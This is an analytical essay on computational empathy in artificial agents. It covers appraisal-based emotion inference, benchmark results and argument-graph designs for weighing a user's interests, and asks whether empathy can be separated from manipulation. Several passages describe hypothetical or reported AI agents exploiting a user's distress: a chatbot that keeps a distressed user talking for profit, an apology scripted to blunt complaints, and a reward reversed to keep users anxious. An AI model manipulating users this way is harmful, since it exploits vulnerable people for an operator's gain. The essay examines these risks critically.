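# Computational empathy in artificial agents and whether it can be separated from manipulation

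## What empathy, persuasion and manipulation mean for a machine

Computational empathy is the attempt to build artificial agents that infer a person's emotional state or perspective and adapt their behaviour to it. The agents range from chatbots to robots, and developers want them for tutoring, games, customer service, companionship, medicine and psychotherapy. Researchers also want working models to test theories about how emotion and thought are related (Yalçın and DiPaola, 2019, *Modeling Empathy*). Such an agent usually relies on a user model, a stored estimate of the person's beliefs, goals, values and emotions. Computational empathy raises the problem of manipulation because an accurate user model helps anyone who wants to influence that person, for good or bad purposes.

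Suppose a user writes to a well-being chatbot late in the evening. Her boss has humiliated her in front of her colleagues, she is still shaking, and she has half written a resignation letter. The chatbot answers that anyone would feel hurt by this and adds, "I really care about you, and am here to support you". *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) gives that line as a plausible reply from an AI care assistant. The chatbot then asks her to keep talking for a while and to leave the letter until morning.

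The same reply could serve three different purposes. If the operator only wants her to calm down and get some sleep, it is comfort. If the operator built the chatbot to talk people out of rash decisions, it is also persuasion, and few would object as long as the chatbot is open about what it is doing. But if the operator earns money for every hour of conversation, and the user model classifies her as lonely and unlikely to leave once someone shows concern, the invitation to keep talking exploits her distress.

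### Kinds of empathy

Psychologists and philosophers use "empathy" for several things. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person thinks, wants or feels, without sharing the feeling. Affective empathy is responding to another person's emotion by feeling a similar one. Compassionate concern is caring about another person's welfare and wanting to relieve their distress. Schaich Borg and Read call this motivated empathy, and many authors call it sympathy or empathic concern.

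In people, understanding another person's state, sharing it and wanting to help can occur separately, and Zaki and Ochsner (2016), in *Empathy*, treat them as separate components. Psychopathy is the standard example. Yalçın and DiPaola report that people with psychopathy have an intact ability to take another's perspective but cannot share that person's emotions. Sharing a feeling can also fail to produce concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* (2008) describes observers so overwhelmed by another's suffering that they attend only to their own distress. Conversely, concern may not need any shared feeling, since a detached recognition that somebody is in need might be enough. This leaves open the possibility that a machine could have a kind of concern for a user without having the user's emotions.

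In *Understanding Empathy*, the philosopher Amy Coplan (2011) defines empathy more narrowly, as simulating what someone else is going through in their own situation without losing track of who is who. The process must be both cognitive and affective. The observer has to imagine states she cannot perceive directly and simulate them, which means replicating or reconstructing the other person's experience while remaining aware that it is the other's. A newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry does not meet this last condition, because it has no clear sense of whose distress it is. A program that only labels a message "sad" does not meet most of the other conditions.

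Current systems have some cognitive empathy, at least in the functional sense that they produce usable estimates of what people think and feel. How much they have depends on what they can represent. In the Sally-Anne test from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires tracking what she saw and therefore believes, but not what she feels. Many older artificial empathy systems instead read an emotion from the user's face in a video feed and chose a learned response. As Schaich Borg and Read point out, these systems had no way to represent what the user could see or know, or what thought lay behind the expression. A language model can at least take in the reason for the user's distress when the user types it out.

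The case for affective empathy is much weaker. Schaich Borg and Read wrote in 2024 that even the most ambitious systems lacked the feelings and social motivations needed to care about a human as humans care about each other. A chatbot's own statements are poor evidence either way, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce "I care about you" whether or not it has any feeling. Schaich Borg and Read also doubt that psychologists' self-report questionnaires would mean much if an AI filled them in. By Coplan's standard, then, there is no good reason to call these systems empathic. A designer can, however, give an agent the user's welfare as an objective. This would be compassionate concern only in a functional sense, but it is the kind of empathy most relevant to manipulation, because it specifies whose interests the agent's other abilities serve.

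### What an AI needs in order to count as empathic

Schaich Borg and Read think that arguing over "real" empathy is mostly a distraction for people who build these systems. They list 17 capabilities that one definition of empathy or another requires, and argue that the right selection depends on the purpose. They work this through for three medical uses: a program that answers medical questions online, an assistant for elderly or disabled people, and a care provider, such as a therapist, whose patients must feel truly cared for. Some of the main differences are these:

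| Capability | Question answerer | Care assistant | Care provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows what the user believes and feels | Useful | Required | Required |
| Learns this partly through feelings of its own | No | No | Required |
| Is consciously aware of what it learns | No | No | Required |
| Has a suitable emotional response, directed at the user's welfare | Optional, imitation will do | Optional, imitation will do | Required, and real |
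| Acts for the user, affects the user and communicates its understanding | Required | Required | Required |

The care provider's column is demanding because Schaich Borg and Read stipulate that the patient must feel cared for without being misled. They leave open whether patients need this to get better. If they do, nobody knew in 2024 how to build such a provider, and a system that only looks like one gets its results by creating a false impression. Present technology could meet the requirements in the other two columns. Even there, imitation is risky, because some users may take comfort from a chatbot that claims to be angry at their boss, while others may find it eerie or dishonest.

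One of the 17 capabilities is showing humility or vulnerability, which research on customer service sometimes counts as empathy. In one hospitality study that Schaich Borg and Read describe, researchers programmed an AI to apologise for a mistake by saying "Sorry, I know you must think I am stupid" and asking for another chance. They expected customers to hold back their annoyance and keep using the service. The apology may well make the encounter more pleasant, but this definition is broad enough to count it as empathy even though its purpose is to protect the company from the customer's reaction.

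So an agent can meet a respectable definition of empathy and still work mainly for somebody other than the user. Schaich Borg and Read warn that such agents could nudge people into buying harmful products, gambling money they cannot spare or giving up private information, and that users who assume all empathy is for their benefit will be easier to influence. They suggest labels, modelled on nutrition labels, that list which capabilities a system has and lacks. Such a label would help the user with the resignation letter to discount the chatbot's "I really care". To protect her from the operator who bills by the hour, it would also have to disclose how the operator makes money.

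### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in politics* that manipulation is a form of power, and that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is important but difficult. For example, a doctor who wants a reluctant patient to take a drug could use any of these four methods.

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's belief or choice by communication, and it may be honest or manipulative. When the doctor explains what the drug does and why she thinks the benefits outweigh the side effects, she is using rational persuasion, which works by giving reasons. Philosophers usually mean this narrower kind when they contrast persuasion with manipulation.

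Deception is deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. The doctor deceives her patient if she claims that no other treatment exists when she knows of two.

Coercion limits the patient's options. If the doctor threatens to discharge him from hospital unless he swallows the pill, the patient may fully understand his situation and still have no reasonable alternative.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) takes an example from the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a doctor wants a patient to take a drug. She makes it clear that she will be upset if he refuses, and he agrees in order to stay on good terms with her, although he is still not convinced that the drug is his best option. She has told him nothing false and has not forced him. Faden, Beauchamp and King count cases like this, which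 lie between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

A workable definition of manipulation is influence short of force that is wrongful because of how it works on the person. This doesn't specify what makes the influence wrong, and philosophers disagree about that. Some say that manipulation bypasses or damages reasoning, others that it tricks or pressures its target. They also dispute whether one feature covers all the cases, and even whether manipulation is always wrong. For example, there is no consensus on whether a surgeon manipulates patients when she truthfully quotes a 90% survival rate, knowing that a 10% death rate would put more of them off.

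Everyday manipulation tactics show the link with empathy most clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Irving, who has run out of reasons to give his friend Tonya and turns to other means. It lists ten tactics he might use, such as making her feel guilty, heightening one of her fears, threatening to sulk, or inducing a mood in which his preferred option looks better than it is. At least half of the ten work through an emotion, and Irving will be better at those the more exactly he knows what Tonya feels. But an emotional appeal, meaning an attempt to evoke an emotion to support a claim or prompt an action, is not inherently manipulative. Pictures of a smoker's lungs, for example, make people afraid of something they have good reason to fear.

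Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends heavily on concealment, which means hiding an aim or fact that would affect how the other person responds. The user with the resignation letter might have closed the app if she had known that the operator charged by the hour. But concealment isn't the only consideration. Many people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, even though the teenager hides nothing.

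### Argument graphs

Some researchers use argument graphs to make the reasoning behind an agent's choices open to inspection. An argument graph is a set of arguments with links showing which ones attack each other and, in some versions, which ones support each other. Dung (1995) introduced the basic form in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. It represents only the attacks between arguments, not their content.

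An example from Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, concerns a man called Ralph, with the letters changed here to follow the direction of attack:

- *a*: Ralph's parents are on holiday, as they are every leap-year spring, so he cannot visit them.
- *b*: It is Mother's Day, so Ralph is visiting his parents and not fishing.
- *c*: It is Sunday, so Ralph is fishing.

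Argument *a* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *c*. An argument is accepted, or "in", if all its attackers are "out", and it is out if at least one attacker is in. Nothing attacks *a*, so *a* is in and *b* is out. Since *b* is the only attacker of *c*, *c* is in, and we can conclude that Ralph is fishing.

Dung states the same idea for sets. An argument *x* is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if, for every argument *y* that attacks *x*, some member of *S* attacks *y*. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and every member is acceptable with respect to the set. In the example, {*a*, *c*} is admissible, but {*c*} is not, because *b* attacks *c* and *c* does not attack *b*. The graph does not always determine which set to accept. If "resign tonight" and "wait until morning" attack each other and no other argument attacks either, each forms an admissible set, and an agent needs another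 rule, such as a ranking of the user's values, to choose between them.

Many argument graphs also need support links because, as *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) explains, people in real debates support arguments as well as attack them. The paper, which uses argument graphs to guide an agent's conduct, counts *A* as indirectly attacking *C* when *A* attacks *B* and *B* supports *C*. *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs* (Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2013) shows that whether this inference is sound depends on what support means. A working electricity meter supports the claim that a lamp will light, and since the lamp cannot light without it, a fault in the meter defeats the claim. An honours degree supports the claim that a student will get a scholarship, but if a low income would also qualify her, she may still get it after a bad mark rules out honours.

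Graphs of this kind let an inspector check that an agent acts only on admissible sets, which never contain two arguments that attack each other or an argument whose attackers go unanswered. The check does not guarantee that the arguments are true or that all the relevant ones are included. Removing *a* from Ralph's graph reverses the result, so that *b* is accepted, *c* is rejected, and anyone who reasons correctly from the graph will conclude that Ralph is at his parents' house. Someone who controls which arguments a person hears can therefore change what she concludes without lying to her. Brännström, Sakama and Nieves (2025), in *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues*, define manipulation so that it can happen "with or without" explicit falsehoods, and give each argument a strength between 0 and 1 to track gradual changes in a person's beliefs. Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026),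 in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, argue that the erratic behaviour of agents built on language models makes formal checks on their dialogues necessary.

### Where a separation might lie

A difference between computational empathy and manipulation could lie in at least four places. It might lie in the design, if some component or constraint let an agent comfort people but kept it from exploiting them. It might lie in the words, so that someone could detect it from the transcript alone. It might lie in the effects, such as whether the user ends up with truer beliefs or with a decision that she still endorses the next day. Or it might lie only in the aims, meaning the objective that the developers trained into the agent and the purpose for which the operator runs it. The chatbot's reply to the user with the resignation letter suggests that a single message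 will often not be enough to tell empathy from manipulation. A longer conversation may provide more evidence, and so may the agent's internal reasoning, if anyone can read it. If the difference lies only in the aims, inspecting the agent's empathic abilities will not reveal it, and users and regulators would have to find out what the agent was trained and deployed to do.

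## How an agent infers what a user feels

To comfort or exploit the user with the resignation letter, an agent first has to estimate what she feels, how strongly, and about what. It might use the words she types, the event she describes, her face or voice if the device records them, and what the user model already contains about her goals.

Since a facial expression alone does not reveal the thought behind it, many designs rely on appraisal, a person's evaluation of a situation against their needs and goals. According to appraisal theories, this evaluation produces the emotion, which is why two people can react differently to the same public criticism. An agent that knows what happened can infer the user's likely emotion from what they wanted, or infer what they care about from the emotion it observes.

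### An email assistant with five emotions

In 2008, Ochs, Pelachaud and Sadek, in *An Empathic Virtual Dialog Agent to Improve Human-Machine Interaction*, described an agent that works forwards from hand-written rules. They began with dialogues between real users and two automated voice services, one about the stock exchange and one about restaurants in Paris. Two annotators marked the places where a user's voice or words suggested a negative emotion. Users tended to get upset when the system failed to do what they wanted, in some cases because it had misunderstood the request. The dialogues contained no positive emotions, so Ochs and colleagues took the conditions for those, and the finer distinctions among the negative ones, from the psychologist Klaus Scherer's appraisal theory. The resulting rules are simple:

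| What happens to the user's intention | Emotion the agent infers |
|---|---|
| It succeeds | Satisfaction |
| It fails | Frustration |
| It fails, but the user can still achieve it another way | Irritation |
| It fails, and the user knows of no other way | Sadness |
| It fails because the agent misunderstood what the user wanted | Anger at the agent |

The emotion's intensity rises with how unexpected the outcome was, how much effort the user made and how much the outcome mattered to her. It falls if she can cope well, and it fades when nothing triggers a new emotion. The programmer has to set some of these values by hand, including how certain the user was of success and how important each intention was.

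The rules ran as a plug-in for an existing type of dialogue agent that keeps explicit records of beliefs and intentions. When a user asks such an agent for information, it infers that she wants to know the answer and expects to get it. The plug-in then checks whether the intention succeeds or fails, so the agent always has a possible cause for the emotion.

In the email assistant built on this plug-in, users picked ready-made sentences from a menu, and a 3D talking head displayed the type of emotion the agent attributed to the user. A request to close a mailbox that was not yet open produced frustration. A request to contact someone called Bobby produced sadness, because the assistant could not do it and had no alternative. If the user chose "No, it is not what I want", the head looked angry, which the designers meant as anger at itself.

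Ochs and colleagues tested the assistant on nine men and nine women with an average age of 35. Each participant used three versions, in an order that varied between participants. One version kept a neutral face, and another showed the empathic emotions. The third showed emotions of the opposite valence (pleasant instead of unpleasant, or the reverse), so the head looked satisfied where the rules called for sadness. After each sequence of four or five requests, participants rated their agreement with 11 statements about the agent and four about its facial expressions on a seven-point scale.

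The empathic version did better than the mismatched one on 13 of the 15 statements. For example, participants found it more pleasant and compassionate, and less irritating, cold and stressful. They also rated the empathic version as more expressive, jovial and cheerful than the neutral face, but the other 12 differences between those two, including "pleasant" and "compassionate", were not significant. The mismatched face did worse than the neutral one on nine statements, so in this experiment showing the wrong emotion harmed participants' impressions more than showing the right one improved them.

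Ochs and colleagues' conclusion that the results validate their rules seems too strong. Participants worked through requests that appeared on a second screen, and the questionnaire covered their impressions of the agent, not their own feelings. The mismatched version also differed from the empathic one in valence, so the comparison can't show whether the rules can distinguish sadness from irritation. Ochs and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot identify the exact emotion a user feels, because mood and personality also affect emotion.

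### Tracing one event through e-GenIA3

The email assistant covers only what users want from the dialogue itself. *e-GenIA3* (Taverner, Vivancos and Botti, 2022) presents a more general approach, extending AgentSpeak, a programming language for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, so that programmers need not design empathy afresh for every application. Appraisal theories differ in how many variables they use (one version of Ira Roseman's has four, Scherer's has 22), and programmers can choose. The default design uses three: how desirable the event is, how likely it was and who caused it.

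Their example involves three agents. Marshall slaps Barney, and Lily, who is in the room, perceives this event:

`slap[subject(Marshall), target(Barney), affective_relevant, interaction_value(-0.5)]`

Lily's program first classifies the event. The label `affective_relevant` marks it as emotional, and the target is somebody other than Lily, so the program sends it to empathic appraisal. If Marshall had slapped Lily, the program would have sent the event to a separate process for her own emotions, which would have produced sadness. This split keeps self and other apart, as Coplan's definition of empathy requires.

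Empathic appraisal assigns values to the three variables and derives the emotion "sorry for", directed at Barney, with high intensity. The next step, regulation, adjusts the emotion to Lily's personality, her mood and her affective link with Barney, a number from −1 (enmity) to 1 (closeness). In the default design the adjusted emotion is

*e′* = (ψ(*e*) · *e* + ψ(*σ*) · *σ*) · *al*

Here *e* is the emotion and *σ* is Lily's current mood, both written as vectors of pleasure, arousal and dominance. The weights ψ come from her personality, and *al* is the affective link. Lily is extraverted and in a good mood, and her link with Barney is only 0.3, so she feels weakly sorry for him. If the link were zero she would feel nothing, and if it were negative the vector would change sign, turning an unpleasant emotion into a pleasant one, as when someone enjoys an enemy's misfortune.

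The program then selects the strongest candidate emotion and stores it in memory with the event. Lily's mood shifts towards that emotion, and the program picks a plan for expressing her empathy in her face, voice or words.

Taverner and colleagues report no test with people, and their formal rules seem to contain at least one mistake. The rules apply the slap's negative interaction value to Lily's link with Barney, the victim, and leave her link with Marshall unchanged. If followed as written, they would make Lily gradually care less about anyone she saw being hurt. A bigger limitation for a chatbot is that events must already be labelled with their target and emotional relevance, so something else would have to derive those labels from a user's message. Empathic appraisal may also use either Lily's concerns or Barney's, and if it uses hers, she may project her own reaction onto him.

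### Working backwards from emotions to values

Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, reverse the direction of inference. They define joy so that it contains a value, meaning something the person wants to be the case:

joy*ᵢ*(*a*, *v*) = *Bᵢ*(*v* ∧ ⟨−*a*⟩¬*v*) ∧ Val*ᵢ*(*v*)

Person *i* is joyful about action *a* and value *v* if *v* is one of *i*'s values and *i* believes that *v* holds now but did not hold before *a*. An observer who knows the action, the emotion and the action's usual effects can work out candidates for *v*.

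Usually, several values could explain an emotion the agent observes. Suppose a robot sees its user drop a cup of coffee and become distressed. She might care about the coffee or about the cup. The robot builds an argument for each possibility, and the two arguments attack each other because Luo and colleagues allow only one value per observed emotion. Luo and colleagues then apply what Dung calls grounded semantics, which first accepts the arguments that nothing attacks and then only those that the accepted arguments defend. Neither argument is acceptable at this point, so the robot draws no conclusion.

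Later the user drops an empty cup and isn't distressed, which gives the robot a blocking argument that she does not care about the cup. Defeating one argument restores another, as in Ralph's graph, so the robot rejects the argument for the cup and accepts the one for the coffee. Further observations can overturn the result.

This method is attractive because it lets an agent withhold judgment and show which observations support each value. But it relies on strong assumptions. A person may well be upset about both the coffee and the cup, and someone who shows no distress may be hiding it. The paper includes no experiment, so it's unclear how often the inferred values would be right.

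### What language models changed

A language model can infer what a user feels without a menu of sentences or a labelled event. In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the structure of appraisal theory but have a language model supply the content. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write out five things before replying: the facts, the user's needs, her appraisal of the facts in light of those needs, the resulting emotion and a strategy for the reply. The model can skip this step for simple messages.

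One EmoLLM example resembles the case of the resignation letter. A user has a deadline tomorrow, her manager has just asked for another revision tonight, and she feels like shutting down. EmoLLM lists these facts and infers that she needs a sense of control and some concrete progress. It appraises the situation as high-pressure and her confidence that she can cope as low, and from this it infers that she feels overwhelmed, anxious and possibly helpless. Its strategy is to steady her first and then offer one small step. It replies that this sounds overwhelming and suggests finding the single most important change the manager asked for.

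Zhang and colleagues compared EmoLLM with the untrained Qwen model in simulated conversations. On scenarios drawn from a dataset of emotional conversations, the share that reached a satisfactory emotional resolution rose from 88.7% with Qwen to 92.1% with EmoLLM, and the score for empathic appropriateness rose from 3.84 to 4.92 out of 5. On scenarios about academic peer review, the success rate rose from 83.4% to 96.2%. Factual accuracy improved on all four datasets. The appraisal structure seems to matter, since a version without it had a success rate of only 86.4% on the emotional conversations. But prompting the untrained model to follow the same appraisal steps gave 91.0%, so much of the gain in success rate may not need special training. Most of the gain in appropriateness does need training, since prompting raised that score only to 4.10.

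These results are weak evidence of whether EmoLLM infers emotions correctly. One language model played the users and a language model judged the outcomes, so the inferences could not be checked against a real person's feelings. In a small blinded check, people ranked 100 sets of conversations and usually preferred EmoLLM's, but they too were judging the quality of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the written reasoning may not faithfully describe how the model arrived at its reply.

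### How accurate the inferences are

Better evidence comes from studies that ask the person who had the emotion. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 adults in the United States a companion app called PAIR for 14 days. In 1,093 sessions, participants described an event and rated their own state on nine-point scales before seeing the app's estimates. The estimates of valence correlated fairly well with these ratings (*r* = 0.67) and were off by 1.2 points on average. The estimates were somewhat worse for dominance, or how much in control the person felt (*r* = 0.54), and poor for arousal, or how activated the person felt (*r* = 0.24).

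PAIR uses Claude Opus 4.8 with a set of appraisal steps. The same model without these steps had an average valence error of 1.33 points, and a method that looks up the emotional associations of words had an error of 1.68. *PAIR* (2026), a second paper on the app, attributes the largest part of the improvement to the model's reading of context, though the appraisal steps also help.

The weak result for arousal matches users' complaints. Eight of the 19 described cases where the app recognized the general direction of a feeling but misjudged its strength. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad". Another began softening her wording so the app would not exaggerate. Part of the problem is that PAIR converted speech to text before estimating anything, which lost tone of voice.

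It is harder to infer what caused a feeling than whether the feeling is positive or negative. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from people who also explained and rated their own appraisals of those events. For 500 of the accounts, five other people read each story and guessed the writer's appraisals and emotions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 predicted the original appraisal ratings slightly better than these readers did. The two models were also better at naming negative emotions, scoring 0.64 and 0.63 against the readers' 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but worse at naming positive ones (0.49 and 0.56 against 0.62). Across the six models tested, predictions were least accurate for appraisals of who was accountable, how much control the person had and how certain things were.

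Yeo and Jaidka's *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) had found a similar gap in older models, which linked emotions to whether events helped or hindered a goal but struggled to link them to who was responsible. This is a serious weakness according to appraisal theories, because blame helps to separate anger from sadness or guilt. A model may detect that the user with the letter feels terrible but fail to identify whether she blames her boss or herself.

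Sun and colleagues also found a reason for caution about copying EmoLLM's design. Models predicted the appraisal ratings better when given the person's own explanation of the event, but when they wrote the explanation themselves, their scores for naming negative emotions fell, by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Claude. The models tended to write in exaggerated emotional language, which may have caused errors at the next step. This seems to conflict with the gain Quan and colleagues found from appraisal steps. The difference may be because PAIR also had a profile of each user and an example event the user had rated, while the models in *CAREBench* had only the story.

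Emotions are harder still to infer from conversation. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 people tagged their own emotions during 200 conversations with chatbots, using 20 emotion words. Eleven models then predicted the tags. Ten scored between 0.13 and 0.14 out of 1 for exact matches, and even with partial credit for similar emotions, the best model scored 0.28. Some of the error comes from the labels, since "jittery" and "nervous" are hard to tell apart. Models that recognised emotions better did not reliably write replies that people liked more, which suggests that a warm reply is weak evidence that an agent has correctly inferred what the user feels.

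### Where the inference breaks

Ambiguity is the most obvious problem, especially when people hold back their feelings. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction*, tested nine models on 480 expert-written items in Chinese and English. Every model was worse at identifying hidden emotions than openly expressed ones. In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as immature, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models interpreted this as hurt, while the answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction. An agent that made this mistake would console someone who was challenging the criticism.

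Cultural variation is likely to matter too, but it is hard to measure. All nine models did worse on hidden emotions in English than in Chinese. GPT-5, for example, scored 58% in Chinese and 32% in English. Lv and colleagues use the two languages as stand-ins for cultures that communicate more explicitly or more implicitly. It would be strange for models developed mainly in English to understand English speakers so much less well, so I suspect that the items or their answer keys are not equivalent in the two languages. *CAREBench* is limited in a different way, because all its participants came from the United States and the United Kingdom.

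Models can also be wrong without any sign of doubt. Sun and colleagues found that models were little better than chance at predicting which appraisals human readers would disagree about, so an agent may give a single answer where people would be divided. Lv and colleagues found that most models overestimated the severity of a crisis when signals conflicted. For example, several assigned a raised risk rating to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday.

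Users may not notice such errors. In the PAIR study, 96% of ratings for feeling understood were 5 or higher out of 7, yet these ratings were almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the estimates. Participants said they felt understood when the app asked follow-up questions and acknowledged their emotions before giving advice. Newer models may well infer emotions more accurately than the ones in these studies, but a user's sense of being understood would still be a poor measure of that accuracy.

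### A map that serves any purpose

When the inference works, the agent learns what a person cares about and fears. It might learn that the user with the resignation letter needs her colleagues' respect, blames her boss, fears looking weak if she stays and feels unable to cope tonight. The chatbot could use this information to comfort her, but a recruiter paid for each placement could use it to get her to resign before she calms down.

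None of the methods above restricts which of these happens. Luo and colleagues' arguments would let an inspector see why an agent attributes a value to someone, and so catch mistakes, but not what the agent will do with that information. PAIR keeps a running summary of each user's recurring concerns and of which advice worked before, which is as useful for finding the user's vulnerabilities as for giving better support. During training, EmoLLM also predicts how a candidate reply would change the user's needs, appraisals and emotions, and is rewarded for predicted improvement. A developer who wanted anxious users could keep the predictor and reverse that part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn of over-trust and "unintended emotional influence".

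Inaccuracy gives users some protection from manipulation, since an agent that misjudges whom an angry user blames will be worse at both soothing and exploiting that anger. But it can hinder comfort more than manipulation. Good comfort often depends on the cause and strength of a feeling, which models infer least well, whereas someone timing a sales pitch may only need to know that the user feels low.

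## How an agent weighs the user's interests by argument

An agent with an accurate user model still needs a rule for when the user's interests conflict with the operator's. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019) propose one in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*. They were worried about web applications that persuade people against their own interests, and wanted agents that would notice such conflicts and settle them in a way everyone could accept. Their "empathic agent" does what is best for itself if this is also best for the other parties, or if they accept it anyway. Otherwise it looks for the outcome that is best for all parties together.

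### Utilities, conflicts and permissions

Every party in this design has a utility function, which assigns a number to each combination of everyone's actions. The agent has to know the other parties' functions as well as its own, and the numbers have to be comparable. Kampik and colleagues therefore split each function into two parts. The first is specific to each party and lists the consequences it would face. The second is a value system, shared by all parties, that assigns a number to each consequence.

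In one example, two cars are at a bottleneck. Car A needs 20 units of time to get through and car B needs 10. If A goes first, A's utility is 1 and B's is 0.8, because B has a long wait. If B goes first, B's utility is 1 and A's is 0.9. If both go at once, they crash, and both utilities are minus infinity.

To test for a conflict of interests, the agent finds the combinations of actions that maximise each party's utility. There is a conflict if no combination is best for everyone:

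arg max *u*₀ ∩ … ∩ arg max *uₙ* = ∅

The cars are in conflict because each does best by going first. Without a conflict, each agent would carry out its part of the best combination.

When there is a conflict, the agent checks its acceptability rules, which specify the actions that are acceptable even though someone would be better off with a different one. Without these rules, an agent would face a conflict whenever it could benefit someone else by making a large sacrifice, and most societies do not expect people to treat every such case as a dispute.

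If the agent's preferred action is not acceptable, it can fall back on the combination of actions with the highest shared utility, which Kampik and colleagues calculate by multiplying the parties' utilities. Adding them seems more intuitive, according to *Empathic Agents* (Kampik, 2019), but multiplying can produce a fairer distribution. For example, utilities of 9 and 1 have a larger sum than 4 and 4 but a smaller product. At the bottleneck, the product is 0.8 if A goes first and 0.9 if B does, so A waits.

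The car example also shows why checking acceptability is not enough. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each car checks only that its own preferred outcome is acceptable. Both outcomes are acceptable, so both cars drive and crash. The improved versions also account for what happens if the other agent reasons in the same way.

### The vodka advertisement

*Implementing Argumentation-enabled Empathic Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2018) applies the design to advertising. A persuader agent chooses which advertisement to show, and a mitigator agent, which represents the user, can end the session if it disapproves of the choice. Showing a vodka ad is worth 3 to the persuader and −100 to the user, while a university ad is worth 1 to the persuader and 10 to the user.

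The agents begin by exchanging these numbers. The vodka ad is best for the persuader and the university ad is best for the user, so there is a conflict. The persuader has a rule that the vodka ad is acceptable even when the user would benefit more from the university ad, so it proposes the vodka ad. The mitigator, which has no such rule, rejects the proposal and attacks the persuader's rule with the argument "Alcoholic".

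Both agents represent the rule and the attack on it as an argument graph. Nothing attacks the argument "Alcoholic", so it is accepted, and the persuader's rule, which it attacks, is rejected. The persuader deletes the rule and compares the ads by shared utility instead, which is 3 × −100 = −300 for the vodka ad and 1 × 10 = 10 for the university ad. It then proposes the university ad, and the mitigator approves it.

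The agents in this example are "lazy": if the persuader's favourite option fails, they choose the one with the highest shared utility. A "full" empathic agent tries its next-best options first. Suppose there were also a cinema ad, worth 2 to the persuader and 4 to the user, and both sides had a rule accepting it. A lazy persuader would still choose the university ad, because its shared utility is 10 and the cinema ad's is 8. A full one would choose the cinema ad, which is worth more to the persuader.

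The same procedure could protect the user with the resignation letter. If a rule allowed the operator to keep distressed people talking for profit, an agent acting for her could attack the rule on the grounds that she needs sleep. But the argument would only remove the operator's permission, and the chatbot's next action would depend on the numbers.

### When neither side wins the argument

An argument may not be settled as clearly as the one about vodka. In another of Kampik and colleagues' examples, the persuader has a rule that allows a steak ad. The mitigator objects that steak is too unhealthy, and the persuader replies that it is healthy enough. The mitigator stands by its objection, so the objection and the reply attack each other.

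This graph has two preferred extensions, which are admissible sets that cannot be made larger. One contains only the objection, and the other contains the rule and the reply. If the two agents picked different extensions, they would disagree about whether the steak ad was allowed.

Kampik and colleagues avoid this by using the maximal ideal extension. A set of arguments is ideal if it is admissible and every preferred extension contains it, and the maximal ideal extension is the largest such set. Every graph has exactly one, so the agents always get the same answer. In the steak example, the two preferred extensions share no arguments, so the maximal ideal extension is empty and the agents reject the rule. This is good for the user because the rule allowed the persuader to put its own interests first, and an unresolved dispute is enough to remove it.

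Grounded semantics, which Luo and colleagues use to infer a person's values, also gives a single answer. Kampik and colleagues consider it too sceptical, because it can reject arguments that no acceptable argument defeats. Suppose the mitigator's objection to the steak ad were "no claim about diet can be trusted", which is itself a claim about diet and so attacks itself. No admissible set can contain that objection, so the only preferred extension is the rule and the reply, and the maximal ideal extension accepts both. Grounded semantics accepts neither, because it starts from arguments that nothing attacks, and here every argument is attacked.

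Neither method checks whether the arguments are true. If the persuader answered "Alcoholic" by saying the user had recovered years ago, and the mitigator had no reply, the vodka ad would be acceptable again, at a cost of 100 to the user. The mitigator therefore has to know enough to answer whatever the persuader might say. A company that makes its money from advertising will usually have more resources to prepare arguments than whoever represents the user.

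### How the numbers can go wrong

The design depends heavily on honest, comparable utilities. The table below shows how changing the utilities affects the vodka example once the persuader's rule has been defeated. Each pair gives the persuader's utility and then the user's.

| Change | Vodka ad | University ad | Choice by product | Choice by sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, −100 | 1, 10 | University | University |
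| Persuader multiplies its figures by 100 | 300, −100 | 100, 10 | University | Vodka |
| Persuader subtracts 6 from its figures | −3, −100 | −5, 10 | Vodka | University |
| Mitigator rates the vodka ad at 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 10 | Vodka | University |

One advantage of multiplying utilities is that the persuader gains nothing by exaggerating all its figures in proportion. But the method fails badly when utilities are negative. If the persuader subtracts 6 from its utility for each ad, it still prefers the same ad by the same margin, but the vodka ad's product becomes −3 × −100 = 300.

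This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose the list also contained an ad worth −2 to the persuader and −50 to the user. The product is −2 × −50 = 100, higher than the university ad's 10, even though both parties would prefer the university ad. A mitigator that used the same calculation would approve the worse ad.

*Empathic Autonomous Agents* partly closes this gap by excluding unacceptable actions before multiplying, but this works only if a rule already forbids the harmful ad. It might be better to consider only options that leave both parties better off than ending the session would, and to multiply their gains.

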